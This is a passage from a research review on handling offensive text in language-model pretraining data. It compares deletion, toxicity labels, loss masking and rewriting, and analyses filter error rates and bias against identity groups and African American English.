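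Later training can also undo a correction. Maini and colleagues gave safety training to models with 1.7 billion parameters, after which all of them refused nearly every harmful request. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless school mathematics problems. The model pretrained on raw web text became nearly four times as likely to comply with harmful requests. Models whose pretraining data had been changed for safety were much more stable.

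The team added its changes one at a time and measured compliance after the mathematics training:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with the safest score | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten versions of moderately unsafe ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on the worst pages | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
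| The same, plus warning tags and a search that avoids them | 8.4% |

Deletion alone made things worse, which suggests that the danger of later training is a better argument for changing the text than for removing it. But the deletion was unusually strict, since even mild profanity kept a page out of the safest group. The biggest improvements came from text and tags that the team had added. A developer could delete every offensive page and still add refusals and moral lessons, but the experiment doesn't show how well that would work. It also doesn't measure offensive wording specifically, because the harmful requests also covered subjects such as hacking and fraud.

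*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) also found that pretraining affects how well refusals survive. The researchers ended one model's pretraining with 500 million tokens of safety text and another's with the same amount of ordinary web text, then gave both the same post-training. On one set of unsafe prompts, refusals eroded less in the model given safety text, which scored 35.7 on their measure of erosion, than in the model given web text, which scored 51.2.

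### Labels in the training text

A label tells the model what kind of text follows. In the simplest version, a program adds a sentence to the start of the passage:

"This is a toxic post. Post: Plonders like you should be driven out of this town."

The model still learns from the abusive text, but it learns to predict abuse after the label that marks text as toxic. When using the model, the developer starts every prompt with the opposite label, "This is a non-toxic post."

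In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) at Nvidia tested labeling training text by toxicity. They cut their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective API. They labeled 90% of the samples that scored 0.5 or more as toxic, and 90% of those below 0.1 as non-toxic. About 65% of the corpus received no label. They gave each model prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and measured how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

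| Method | Reduction in the chance of a toxic continuation |
|---|---|
| Labels, with the non-toxic label in the prompt | 61% |
| Labels, with nothing in the prompt | About 7% |
| Removing toxic samples and replacing them with harmless ones | 17% |

These results are averages over four models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, and the gains from labels and filtering were slightly larger at 8.3 billion. Labels did not lower scores on general benchmarks, and they improved detection of offensive text by 1.3%. Filtering improved detection by 2.5% when the removed documents were replaced. When the team removed toxic documents without replacing them, detection got 8% worse, so the damage from a filter may come partly from having less training text.

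The main weakness, shown in the second row of the table, is that a labelled model is less toxic than a filtered one only if the prompt includes the right label. Anyone who has the model can use the toxic label instead, which makes it easy to request abusive text.

A cruder label also worked better than a precise one. In one comparison, the team wrote Perspective's exact score in front of each sample, such as "toxicity: 0.67", and toxicity fell by only 7%. When they used two values, 0.1 and 0.5, it fell by 36%. This may be because each label appears far more often when there are only two.

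When Li and colleagues tried this kind of label on Olmo-1B, it lowered the ToxiGen score to 18.99 but left the RealToxicityPrompts score almost unchanged, at 30.09. If they labelled C4 alone, the test may have been unfair, because the word list had already removed much of the text from which the model could have learned what "toxic" means.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) put a "good" or "bad" marker before every sentence, based on its Detoxify score, and found that this worked much better than one marker per document. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. When they started each text with the "good" marker, the model's writing had an average toxicity of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for ordinary training. Filtering produced the second-lowest toxicity. The model trained with markers did about as well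 as the ordinary one on language tests, though its writing was slightly less varied.

They also tested correcting a model afterwards, by training ordinary models on 50% or 90% of the data and introducing the markers only for the remainder. Neither model became as clean as the one that had markers from the start, even though the remainder was a far larger share of training than post-training usually is. This counts against leaving offensive text unmarked and dealing with it later. But the models were tiny, and the comparison did not include the kind of preference training that worked well for Li and colleagues.

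The warning tags in the last row of Maini and colleagues' table work on a similar principle. The team inserted a tag throughout each unsafe page. As the trained model generates text, a program checks one step ahead and drops the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the tag. A model trained with the tag only during fine-tuning complied with about 30% of harmful requests, compared with 8.4% for the model trained with it during pretraining.

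### When the labels are wrong

Labels come from the same classifiers as deletions, so they contain the same errors. Suppose a classifier marks the Velmaran street-party invitation as toxic. The page stays in the corpus, which is better than losing it, and the model can still learn what a street party is. But when a developer asks for non-toxic text, the model will be a little less likely to write like the Velmarans who issued the invitation. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's bias against marginalised groups could affect their method.

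Labels are also less useful when many of them are wrong. In the table of invented figures near the start of this reference, six in ten of the pages the filter caught were harmless. A model trained with those labels would learn that "toxic" text is mostly ordinary prose, so the opposite label would be less effective at keeping abuse out of its answers.

The published gains may also be inflated. Prabhumoye and colleagues used Perspective both to assign the labels and to score the results, and Korbak and colleagues did the same with Detoxify. A model can do well on such a test by avoiding whatever the classifier flags, including harmless slang, while still expressing contempt that the classifier fails to detect. Filtering studies that score results with their own filter have the same problem, so the comparison between labeling and filtering is probably more reliable than either figure alone.

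### Masking words instead of deleting pages

Labels leave the model practising how to write abuse. Masking avoids this by changing which words count in training. Training normally lowers the total of a model's errors in predicting each word. With masking, the total leaves out the offensive words:

L = −Σ (1 − lᵢ) log p(xᵢ | the words before xᵢ),

where lᵢ is 1 for an offensive word and 0 for any other. The model can still see the masked words when it predicts later ones. Take this passage:

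"Plonders like you should be driven out of this town. A moderator removed this comment for racist abuse."

A training document might quote an insult in its first sentence and later describe it as "racist abuse". If a program masks the first sentence, leaving it in the model's input but out of the training loss, the model isn't trained to write the insult. But the model still has to learn something about what the insult means to predict the word "racist" before "abuse".

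Wang, Finlayson and colleagues tested this by training OLMo 1B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, on its last 4 billion tokens. They replaced about 5% of those tokens with Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. The masked model recognised toxic comments better than a model trained on the same documents without masking, and it wrote much less toxic text. Training on only the harmless sentences from Reddit did not improve recognition, so the gain seems to come from reading the abuse. Masking did not change perplexity on ordinary text.

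The team's second experiment shows a drawback more clearly. They trained OLMo on facts about invented authors and masked the authors' names. The model gave a name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary training, but the share of fully correct answers also fell, from 28.2% to 20.8%. A model may learn somewhat less about things it is never trained to name.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, mask or remove single tokens for the opposite reason, to stop a model from learning a subject. Applied to the court report from the start of this reference, removal would produce:

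"The witness said that the defendant called her a [hidden] before he struck her."

The rest of the report survives.

Their experiments concern medicine, not offensive text. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters while hiding medical tokens. The largest predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. For the same effect on medicine, hiding tokens also did less harm to related subjects, though it slightly lowered biology scores.

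One of their comparisons supports the case for masking abuse. They fine-tuned the filtered models on medical text and measured how much of it each needed to match an unfiltered model. Models that had never seen the medical tokens needed about four times as much as models that had seen them masked. Masked words therefore seem to teach a model something, which is useful for recognising abuse, though it is a drawback when the aim is to hide dangerous knowledge.

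Rathi and Radford also found that models trained without medical tokens learned to refuse medical questions at least as well as unfiltered ones. A later section on filtering knowledge and behaviour explains how differences between the tasks account for the apparent contradiction with Li and colleagues. A model can refuse medical questions based on their unfamiliar words, but it can't recognise polite contempt that way, because every word in "Velmarans are simply not suited to positions of trust" is familiar. For the same reason, it is unclear which tokens a filter should hide in that sentence, and hiding all of them would amount to deleting the sentence.

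### Rewriting the corpus

Rewriting replaces an offensive passage with a milder one. A program might turn "Plonders like you should be driven out of this town" into "Some residents object to Velmarans living in this town." The second sentence still records that the hostility exists.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, built a pipeline called HSPD that does this in three steps:

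1. A language model receives the text and an instruction to rewrite it without the toxic content.
2. As it writes, a program compares its predictions with those of a small model trained on hateful text, and lowers the scores of words that the hateful model favours. The more the two models disagree, the more words it suppresses.
3. The program produces 18 versions, three at each of six levels of randomness, and keeps the one with the best combined score for low toxicity and similarity to the original.

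The researchers rewrote texts from the hate-speech dataset of Vidgen and colleagues and fine-tuned existing models on 640 of the rewritten texts. For GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 0.54 to 0.18. (The abstract gives the starting point as 0.42, but that is the score of the best earlier methods.) Accuracy on MMLU fell from 31.8% to 30.8%. Writing quality declined more, with perplexity rising from 17.5 to 21.5 and the variety of word pairs falling by about half. With Llama 2, toxicity fell from 0.59 to 0.16, but perplexity more than doubled.

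Fine-tuning on 640 short texts adapts an existing model, so these results provide little evidence about rewriting a whole pretraining corpus. The new method of suppressing the hateful model's words may also not always be necessary. For Llama 2, texts rewritten with the instruction alone reduced toxicity to 0.25, and a simpler existing suppression method worked as well as the new one.

The last step of the pipeline has a more basic problem. If t is a version's toxicity and s its similarity to the original, the program chooses the version with the highest value of

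0.5(1 − t) + 0.5s.

Suppose that "Velmarans ought to consider leaving this town" has a toxicity of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.9, while "Velmarans are welcome in this town" has a toxicity of 0.01 and a similarity of 0.6. The scores are 0.90 and about 0.80, so the program keeps the first sentence. A rule that rewards preserving a text's meaning will also preserve prejudice when that meaning is prejudiced.

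In at least one of the published samples, the rewritten text still reads, "I can't help but feel uneasy when a black male enters my bookshop." The pipeline removed the swearing but left contempt expressed in ordinary words, which later filters are less likely to catch.

Maini and colleagues rewrote text on a much larger scale, producing more than 100 billion tokens, and asked for added context instead of a close paraphrase. They turned moderately unsafe pages into lessons, podcasts or conversations that explain why the subject is sensitive. Adding these rewrites to the safest pages reduced compliance with harmful requests, as shown in the team's table. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes a similar attempt in which Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 rewrote 100,000 pairs of 4chan messages to remove the abuse but keep any useful facts.

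Rewriting offensive text can lose facts. One example from Maini and colleagues is a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption gives the place and date, describes the three victims' bodies, and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a child asks about a picture "from a long time ago" and a parent explains that lynching was connected to racism. The published opening of this conversation omits the town, the year and the souvenir trade, and mentions trees that are not in the caption. A model trained on it learns that lynching was wrong, but learns less about what happened than it would from the caption.

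Rewriting can also make testimony less accurate. If a witness says that a man called her a plonder, "he used an inappropriate term" is a worse record of the crime. Dialect may be lost too, because language models tend to rewrite in standard prose. Shao and colleagues report that their pipeline removed non-standard spellings along with toxic words, and they acknowledge that it can weaken tone, sarcasm and emotion. A small direct comparison, discussed later, examines whether rewriting reduces prejudice more than deletion does.

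Deletion would have lost the caption and the testimony completely, as defenders of rewriting can point out, but it would not have attributed to people things they never said, as a bad rewrite does. A developer could reduce this damage by labelling quotations and first-person accounts and leaving them unchanged, although somebody would then have to build a classifier that can tell testimony from abuse.

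## How often filters are wrong, and which groups' mentions they remove

Developers must find offensive text before they can delete, label, mask or rewrite it, so errors in the filter they use to find it affect every approach except leaving the text alone.

Suppose a filter screens a million pages, 2% of which are offensive. It catches 80% of the offensive pages and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones. Among harmless pages that mention Velmarans, it wrongly flags 12%, perhaps because many of the offensive examples in its training data also mentioned them.

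| | Typical pages | Pages that mention Velmarans |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Offensive pages removed | 16,000 | 160 |
| Harmless pages removed | 29,400 | 1,176 |
| Precision | 35% | 12% |

Almost two in three of the typical pages that the filter removes are harmless, compared with nearly nine in ten of the removed pages that mention Velmarans.

Precision won't always reveal this kind of unfairness. If 10% of the pages that mention Velmarans were offensive, the filter would remove 800 offensive pages and 1,080 harmless ones. Its precision on these pages would be 43%, higher than on typical pages, but it would still remove harmless pages that mention Velmarans at four times the usual rate.

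The total share of pages removed can also mislead. In that case, the filter would remove 19% of pages about Velmarans and 4.5% of typical pages, but part of the gap would come from offensive pages that it was right to remove. Comparing false positive rates avoids this problem, but someone must first decide which pages are harmless. The main audits of pretraining filters skip this step and report how much text about each group a filter flags.

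Harmless pages that discuss hate or violence are also much harder to classify than other harmless pages. In FineWeb, another large web corpus, Mendu and colleagues found that 0.3% of pages promote hate or violence and 3.5% discuss it neutrally. If a filter removed 80% of the first kind, 20% of the second and nothing else, only about 26% of the pages it removed would promote hate or violence. Neutral discussion is about twelve times as common as promotion in FineWeb, but only about six times as common in raw Common Crawl, probably because quality filters discard shopping sites and keep news.

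### Accuracy on a random sample

Published test scores rarely reflect how uncommon offensive text is. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how much this affects scores, using a random sample of 240,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. The sample had 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three people labelled every tweet, and on average 0.7% were hateful.

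The researchers tested Perspective API, open classifiers and two small language models. They scored each one by average precision, which averages a filter's precision over every level of recall as the threshold falls.

| Test material | Average precision |
|---|---|
| HateCheck's short test sentences | 87.2% |
| Existing academic datasets | 40% |
| Random tweets | 9.4% |

Even the best tool never had both precision and recall above 50% at the same threshold, in any language or country. The best tools averaged 23.1% on the European languages and 9.3% on Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. More training data did not seem to help much. The tools did better where researchers had studied the same groups that people attacked.

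Many false alarms were insults that did not attack anyone for belonging to a group. Flagging these is an error if the filter is meant to catch only hate speech, but correct if the developer wants to remove all offensive language. Other false alarms were tweets that quoted someone else's hate speech, and replies that nobody could judge without the rest of the conversation.

Reviewers would have had to read at least the highest-scoring 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. Out of 100,000 tweets, that means reading 10,000 to find about 560 hateful ones. A social network could pay reviewers to do this, but a pretraining filter that deleted all 10,000 would remove about 17 non-hateful tweets for each hateful one.

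Web pages are longer and less conversational than tweets, so these figures may not apply exactly to them. Some figures are also imprecise, since the Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets. Newer models are probably more accurate, but if 0.7% of tweets were hateful, a model that correctly classified 96% of hateful tweets and 96% of all others would still be wrong about most of the tweets it flagged, and only about 14% of them would be hateful.

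### Which people's names the filters remove

Developers seldom publish error rates for their own filters, and many no longer describe the filters at all. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 model reports and found no description of filtering for harmful text in those on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and seven other models. The earliest reports, such as the one on BERT, contain little about harmful text. Later reports disclosed more, but most of the recent ones include neither the filtering code nor its results. Companies may still filter text without describing how, but outsiders then can't check whom the filters affect.

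Stranisci and Hardmeier therefore ran seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 English pages from the August 2024 Common Crawl. The filters included Hatebase, a list of slurs and other hateful terms, and profanity-check, an open classifier. A program found people's names and matched them to Wikidata, a public database that records gender and place of birth. The researchers divided people into Western and "post-colonial" groups, placing African Americans and some other minorities in the second. They counted how many mentions of each group the filters would remove.

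| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality filter trained on Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
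| Quality filter trained on OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

For each of the five filters aimed at harmful text, a group of women had the highest removal rate, although the differences for Perspective were negligible. The C4 word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men.

The C4 list slightly reduced women's share of all mentions, from 21.5% to 21.2%. The quality filter trained on OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had recommended, raised their share to 24.7%. The quality filter therefore probably matters more to a developer who cares how often women appear in a corpus.

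The experiment may understate the word lists' effect, because the researchers removed only the sentence that contained a listed word, while C4's filter removed the whole page, including any mentions of other people.

Nobody read the removed sentences to see which were harmless, so these figures are not false positive rates. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering. Some of the gap therefore reflects sexual content that a developer might want to remove, as Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge.

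Other matches were probably mistakes. The C4 list's most frequent match was "dick", but every sentence in the experiment named someone, so many of these matches may have been the name Dick. Hatebase's most frequent matches included "married to", which is common in harmless biographies.

The filters also often flagged different sentences. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. Together the two flagged about 3,900 sentences, but only about 950 of these were flagged by both. A developer who removed every sentence that either one flagged would delete about four times as many as a developer who removed only those that both flagged.

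The quality filters kept most of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged, and kept them at a higher rate than sentences overall. According to the paper's table, the filter trained on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of the flagged ones (the paper's text gives 93.5% for the second figure). The filter trained on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones, which raised the flagged sentences' share of the corpus by about a quarter.

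### Transgender people, women and Central Americans

In a later paper, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Hardmeier and three colleagues compared four pretraining filters with three safety models, which developers use to screen a chatbot's prompts and replies. This time they also looked for words that refer to genders and nationalities, which let them include people who are not in Wikidata.

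| Sentences that mention | C4 word list | Dolma's classifier | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Western Europeans | 46.4% | 29.0% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
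| Central Americans | 99.3% | 8.1% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

The C4 list and all three safety models flagged mentions of transgender people more often than those of cisgender people, and mentions of women more often than those of men. Dolma's classifier and Hatebase flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than those of cisgender people, and the fourth filter, HateBERT, flagged almost nothing. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that every system they tested flags marginalised groups too often.

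The rates are very high because the researchers calculated them only for the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. This method can give two groups different rates even when a filter treats them identically. For example, suppose the C4 list flags 100 of 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the other filters flag another 100 sentences about the first group but only 25 about the second. Among the flagged sentences, the list's rate is then 50% for the first group (100 of 200) and 80% for the second (100 of 125).

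This effect probably explains much of the figures for Central Americans. The other three filters flagged few of those sentences, so if every sentence in the set had at least one flag, the C4 list must have flagged at least 91% of them. The safety models' high rates suggest that these particular sentences were mostly sexual, perhaps because they came from a few repetitive sites. The figures don't show that the C4 list would remove 99% of all sentences about Central Americans.

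The published rates also conflict with the researchers' description of the set. If every sentence was flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates for any group should add up to at least 100%, but for men they add up to 77%. The researchers may have used lower thresholds to choose the sentences than to calculate the rates.

The comparison between women and men is more believable for the safety models, because the researchers did not use them to choose the sentences. But the C4 list, which contains mainly sexual words, had flagged a larger share of the sentences about women, so the safety models may have been responding to sexual content rather than to the mention of a woman.

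Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the safety models flagged. One sentence they would have kept described two film characters, one of them an African-American drag queen.

The 88.5% figure is not the share of all removed text that is harmless, because the researchers deliberately chose more sentences on which the filters and safety models disagreed, so the sample had too few clear cases. They also asked the students to weigh the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, so a student could find a sentence offensive and still keep it. For example, the students would have kept an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because removing it might make sex workers less visible, but they marked a similar advertisement for webcam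 performers for removal.

The two students agreed on 85% of the sentences, but their kappa was only 0.46 because both kept most of them. If they removed sentences equally often, each removed about one in six, and the other agreed with only about 55% of those removals. The study is still good evidence that readers would restore a lot of what these filters delete, but it can't establish how much.

### The same sentence about different groups

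Flag rates are hard to interpret because sentences about women and sentences about men differ in more than the words "woman" and "man". Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, avoided this problem by changing only the group named in each sentence. They took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, and filled each with seven groups in turn: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. They asked four recent language models whether each sentence was hateful.

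Most of the differences in false positives between groups disappeared when the test sentences had the same wording for each group. On the full set of test sentences, one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. With the same wording, the gap shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the model's 13 false alarms about Black people contained reclaimed slurs, which the full test includes only for some groups.

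This suggests that the model reacted mainly to slurs and much less to mentions of Black people. Real crawls do contain reclaimed slurs, though. A filter with this weakness would delete the Velmaran street-party invitation but keep most other harmless pages about Velmarans, so it would remove more of what Velmarans write than of what other people write about them.

Models still missed hatred against some groups more often than others. Hy4 Preview, a model from Tencent, missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other six groups. For DeepSeek Flash, the gap was 4.4 points. In 30 sentence templates, Hy4 missed the sentence about women but caught it for another group. In 22 of these, its explanations described the contempt for women as personal dislike or as not aimed at a group, but described the same words about another group as an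 attack on that group.

Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The gaps for women shrank only slightly, possibly by chance, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4 also missed more hatred of immigrants than before. The definition omits immigration status, and Hy4's explanations sometimes cited that omission. Developers who filter with a written definition should therefore check what happens to groups it leaves out.

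The test sentences are short and artificial, and all four models come from Chinese developers, so other models may behave differently. But Tonneau and colleagues found a similar pattern in human-labelled tweets. In seven of their 12 samples, hatred based on gender was overrepresented among the hateful tweets that the best tools missed. A developer who combined the C4 word list with a model like Hy4 might therefore remove more ordinary text about women than about men, while missing a larger share of the hatred directed at women than of the hatred directed at other groups.

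### What filters miss

Word lists miss abuse that contains none of their words. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) describes a set of tweets that researchers collected without searching for hateful words. About one in eight of the hateful tweets contained no word from a standard list (14.6 for every 100 that did), so even perfect matching would miss them. Hateful tweets made up 14% of the set, far more than in a random sample, and the collection method may have favoured tweets with obvious slurs, so the true share missed may be higher.

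Google's word-list filter also removed nearly all the ordinary swearing from C4 but left many possible slurs. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, searched C4 with a different word list and found only 47 uses of offensive words unrelated to minority groups, but 158,000 uses of potentially offensive words for minorities. Some of these 158,000 uses may be quotations or reclaimed uses, and they amount to only about one word in a million.

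Elazar and colleagues also ran a classifier, which flagged 5.75% of C4's documents. That sounds like a serious failure of the word list, but the researchers counted a document as toxic if the classifier flagged even one sentence. If a document has 20 sentences and the classifier wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless sentences, it will flag

1 − 0.997²⁰ = 5.8%

of completely harmless documents. False alarms alone could therefore explain the result.

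Counting the slurs left in filtered text can exaggerate how much abuse a filter missed, because the count includes pages that use the words harmlessly. Word-list filters delete too much for the same reason. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, searched filtered web text that a Swiss project had prepared for training a language model. They used lists of slurs and curses in several languages, and exact searches for the German terms returned about 5,300 pages per term on average. The best matches for "Halt die Fresse", roughly "shut your face", included a joke encyclopedia, a dictionary of translations and a shop selling a mug.

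Altered spellings can also help hateful text get past a filter. Nine of the 32 hateful sentences about women that Hy4 missed had altered spellings. Wang and Song found that the model often missed the same sentences in ordinary spelling too, so the altered spelling was probably not the only reason.

Classifiers can also miss plainly toxic pages. When Mendu and colleagues tested HateBERT, which was trained on text from Reddit communities banned for abuse, it found only 29% of the pages that the GPT-4 Omni prompt had labelled toxic. The test was somewhat unfair because it also covered subjects, such as self-harm and illegal activity, that a hate classifier is not designed to find.

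Using several filters together does not catch everything either. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* ran the safety models on 257,210 sentences that had passed all four of its filters. MD-Judge put 2,948 of them in its category for toxicity and harmful portrayals of groups, but nobody checked how many of those labels were right. If the students' judgements applied here, they would have removed only about 9% of the flagged sentences, or roughly 260. The sample they judged was too unusual for this to be more than a rough indication.

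### What a fair comparison would need

Advocates of fixed rules and advocates of human review each cite studies of the other method's mistakes, but those studies use different text and definitions. A fair comparison would start by applying every method to the same random sample of web pages.

A random sample contains very little hateful text. *NaijaHate* (2024) labelled about 30,000 random Nigerian tweets and found that only 0.16% were hateful, or about 48, which is too few to measure a filter's recall precisely. It also labelled a pooled sample of the 200 highest-scoring tweets from each of ten models. The pooled sample contains far more hateful tweets, and the models that selected them make different kinds of mistakes, but it misses any hateful tweets that none of the ten models scored highly.

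A developer can get some of both advantages by reading a larger share of the flagged pages than of the others and then correcting for the difference. Suppose a filter flags 40,000 of a million pages. Reviewers read 2,000 of the flagged pages, or one in 20, and 2,000 of the other 960,000, or one in 480. If they find 700 offensive pages in the first group and 8 in the second, they can estimate that the filter caught 700 × 20 = 14,000 offensive pages and missed 8 × 480 = 3,840. That gives a precision of 35% and a recall of about 78%, though the recall estimate is still rough because it depends on only eight pages. The researchers who chose extra disagreements for their 500 sentences could have used the same correction to estimate how readers would judge flagged text in general.

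The study should use two separate groups of readers, because human review will appear perfect if the same people both clean the sample and decide the correct answers. The first group should clean the sample as a developer's reviewers would, with the usual time limits and instructions. The second group should then judge each page with enough time and context, and the study should score the rules, the classifiers and the first group against the second group's judgments.

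The panel should include several people from each group the text discusses. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) used ratings from 16,221 people in the United States to estimate the effect of having people from different demographic groups choose which comments to remove. Who chose affected how much toxicity each group still perceived in the comments that remained. Two students, or the eleven Cohere employees who checked the trigger phrases, are too few to represent all the groups affected. Members of the same group also disagree, so the study should publish their individual judgements along with the majority view.

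Finally, the study should count both the harmless pages removed and the offensive pages kept for each group. It should compare the methods at the same total number of removals, so that differences in strictness do not affect the comparison. Large differences between groups take fewer pages to detect than small ones. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the panel needs about 130 harmless pages per group to distinguish a false positive rate of 3% from one of 12%, and about 5,300 to distinguish 3% from 4%.

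## What filters do to text in minority dialects

The audits of identity mentions measure what happens to text about a group. A filter can also remove text that members of the group write, on any subject, because it reacts to how they write. Most research on this problem concerns AAE, which has its own grammar:

- Speakers can leave out "is" or "are", as in "She at the library studying."
- An unchanged "be" marks a habit. "He be driving" means that he drives regularly, not that he is driving now.
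- Several negatives can express a single one, as in "I ain't bothering nobody."

Filters can misjudge harmless sentences because of their vocabulary. In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective API gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. A friendly greeting that ended in a reclaimed slur scored 90%, while "What's up, bro!" scored 7%.

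The C4 word list includes the spelling of that slur that many African Americans use among themselves. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, compared people who mostly tweeted in AAE with people who mostly tweeted in White-aligned English, a term for English typical of White Americans. The word appeared in about 2.25% of the first group's tweets and 0.15% of the second group's. If it turned up at random, the chance of finding it at least once on a page of 30 such posts would be

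1 − (1 − 0.0225)³⁰ = 49%

for AAE and about 4% for White-aligned English. A single entry on the list could therefore cause a very large gap in removals. The real gap from this word is probably smaller, because people who use it tend to use it repeatedly.

Classifiers have a further problem, because a labeller who doesn't speak AAE may mistake a harmless phrase for an insult.

### The audit of C4

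Dodge and colleagues tested whether the C4 list removes more AAE than other English. They thought it impractical and ethically questionable to guess who had written each page, so they classified the language with a dialect classifier that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had built in 2016 from 60 million tweets with known locations. Blodgett and colleagues had matched the locations to US census data so that the classifier could learn which words are typical of areas with more Black, Hispanic, White or other residents. The classifier gives each page a probability for each of four varieties of English, and Dodge and colleagues assigned the page to the most likely one. They then compared the corpus with and without the word-list filter.

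| Variety assigned to the page | Pages the list removed | Share of C4 after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| AAE | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | About 2% |

Pages marked as AAE were almost seven times as likely to be lost as pages marked as White-aligned.

The researchers also used a program to sort a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters were largely sexual, and they held 31% of the pages, so sexual material was probably less than half of what the list removed. The other 69% could still include harmful pages, such as hateful ones in a cluster about politics.

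For 22 kinds of identity mention, the team calculated

log [p(mention and removal) / (p(mention) × p(removal))],

which is above zero if the list removes pages with that mention more often than pages in general. Mentions of sexual orientation scored higher than mentions of race or ethnicity. The researchers then read a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They found nothing offensive or sexual in 22% of the pages with "lesbian" and 36% of the pages with "gay", several of which discussed same-sex marriage or dating. By their reading, then, most of these removals did catch the kind of text the list was meant to catch. With so few pages, either percentage could easily be off by ten points or more.

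The audit doesn't cover C4's language filter, which keeps a page only if a detector assigns at least a 99% probability that it is in English. Davidson and colleagues cite research showing that widely used detectors are more likely to misclassify AAE as another language. Any AAE pages lost at that step are missing from both versions of the corpus, so the 42% doesn't include them.

### How much of the removed text was AAE

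The 42% depends on a classifier trained on tweets, which may not work well on web pages. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Data Caricatures*. They first repeated the count with the same classifier and found 447,032 pages marked as AAE without the word list and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%, which is fairly close to the original figure. Page length probably doesn't explain the loss, because a word list tends to spare shorter pages, and in another web corpus the pages confidently marked as AAE were about a third shorter than those marked as White-aligned.

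The team then asked three native AAE speakers, all trained in linguistics or language technology, to read about a thousand of the marked pages from C4 and look for any features or terms associated with AAE.

| Classifier's probability that the page is AAE | Pages in C4 | Pages where readers found AAE |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 60–70% | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 70–80% | 4,319 | 36.7% |
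| 80–90% | 922 | 30.9% |
| Over 90% | 120 | 23.0% |

The readers found AAE in about four in ten pages, after weighting by the number of pages in each row. The classifier did worst where it was most confident. Many of the pages without AAE were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. Such a list may look more like AAE than a real conversation does to a classifier that counts words, because most words in a conversation are common to every kind of English.

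The table covers only about a fifth of the pages marked as AAE. The readers did not check the rest, for which AAE was the most likely variety but had a probability below 50%.

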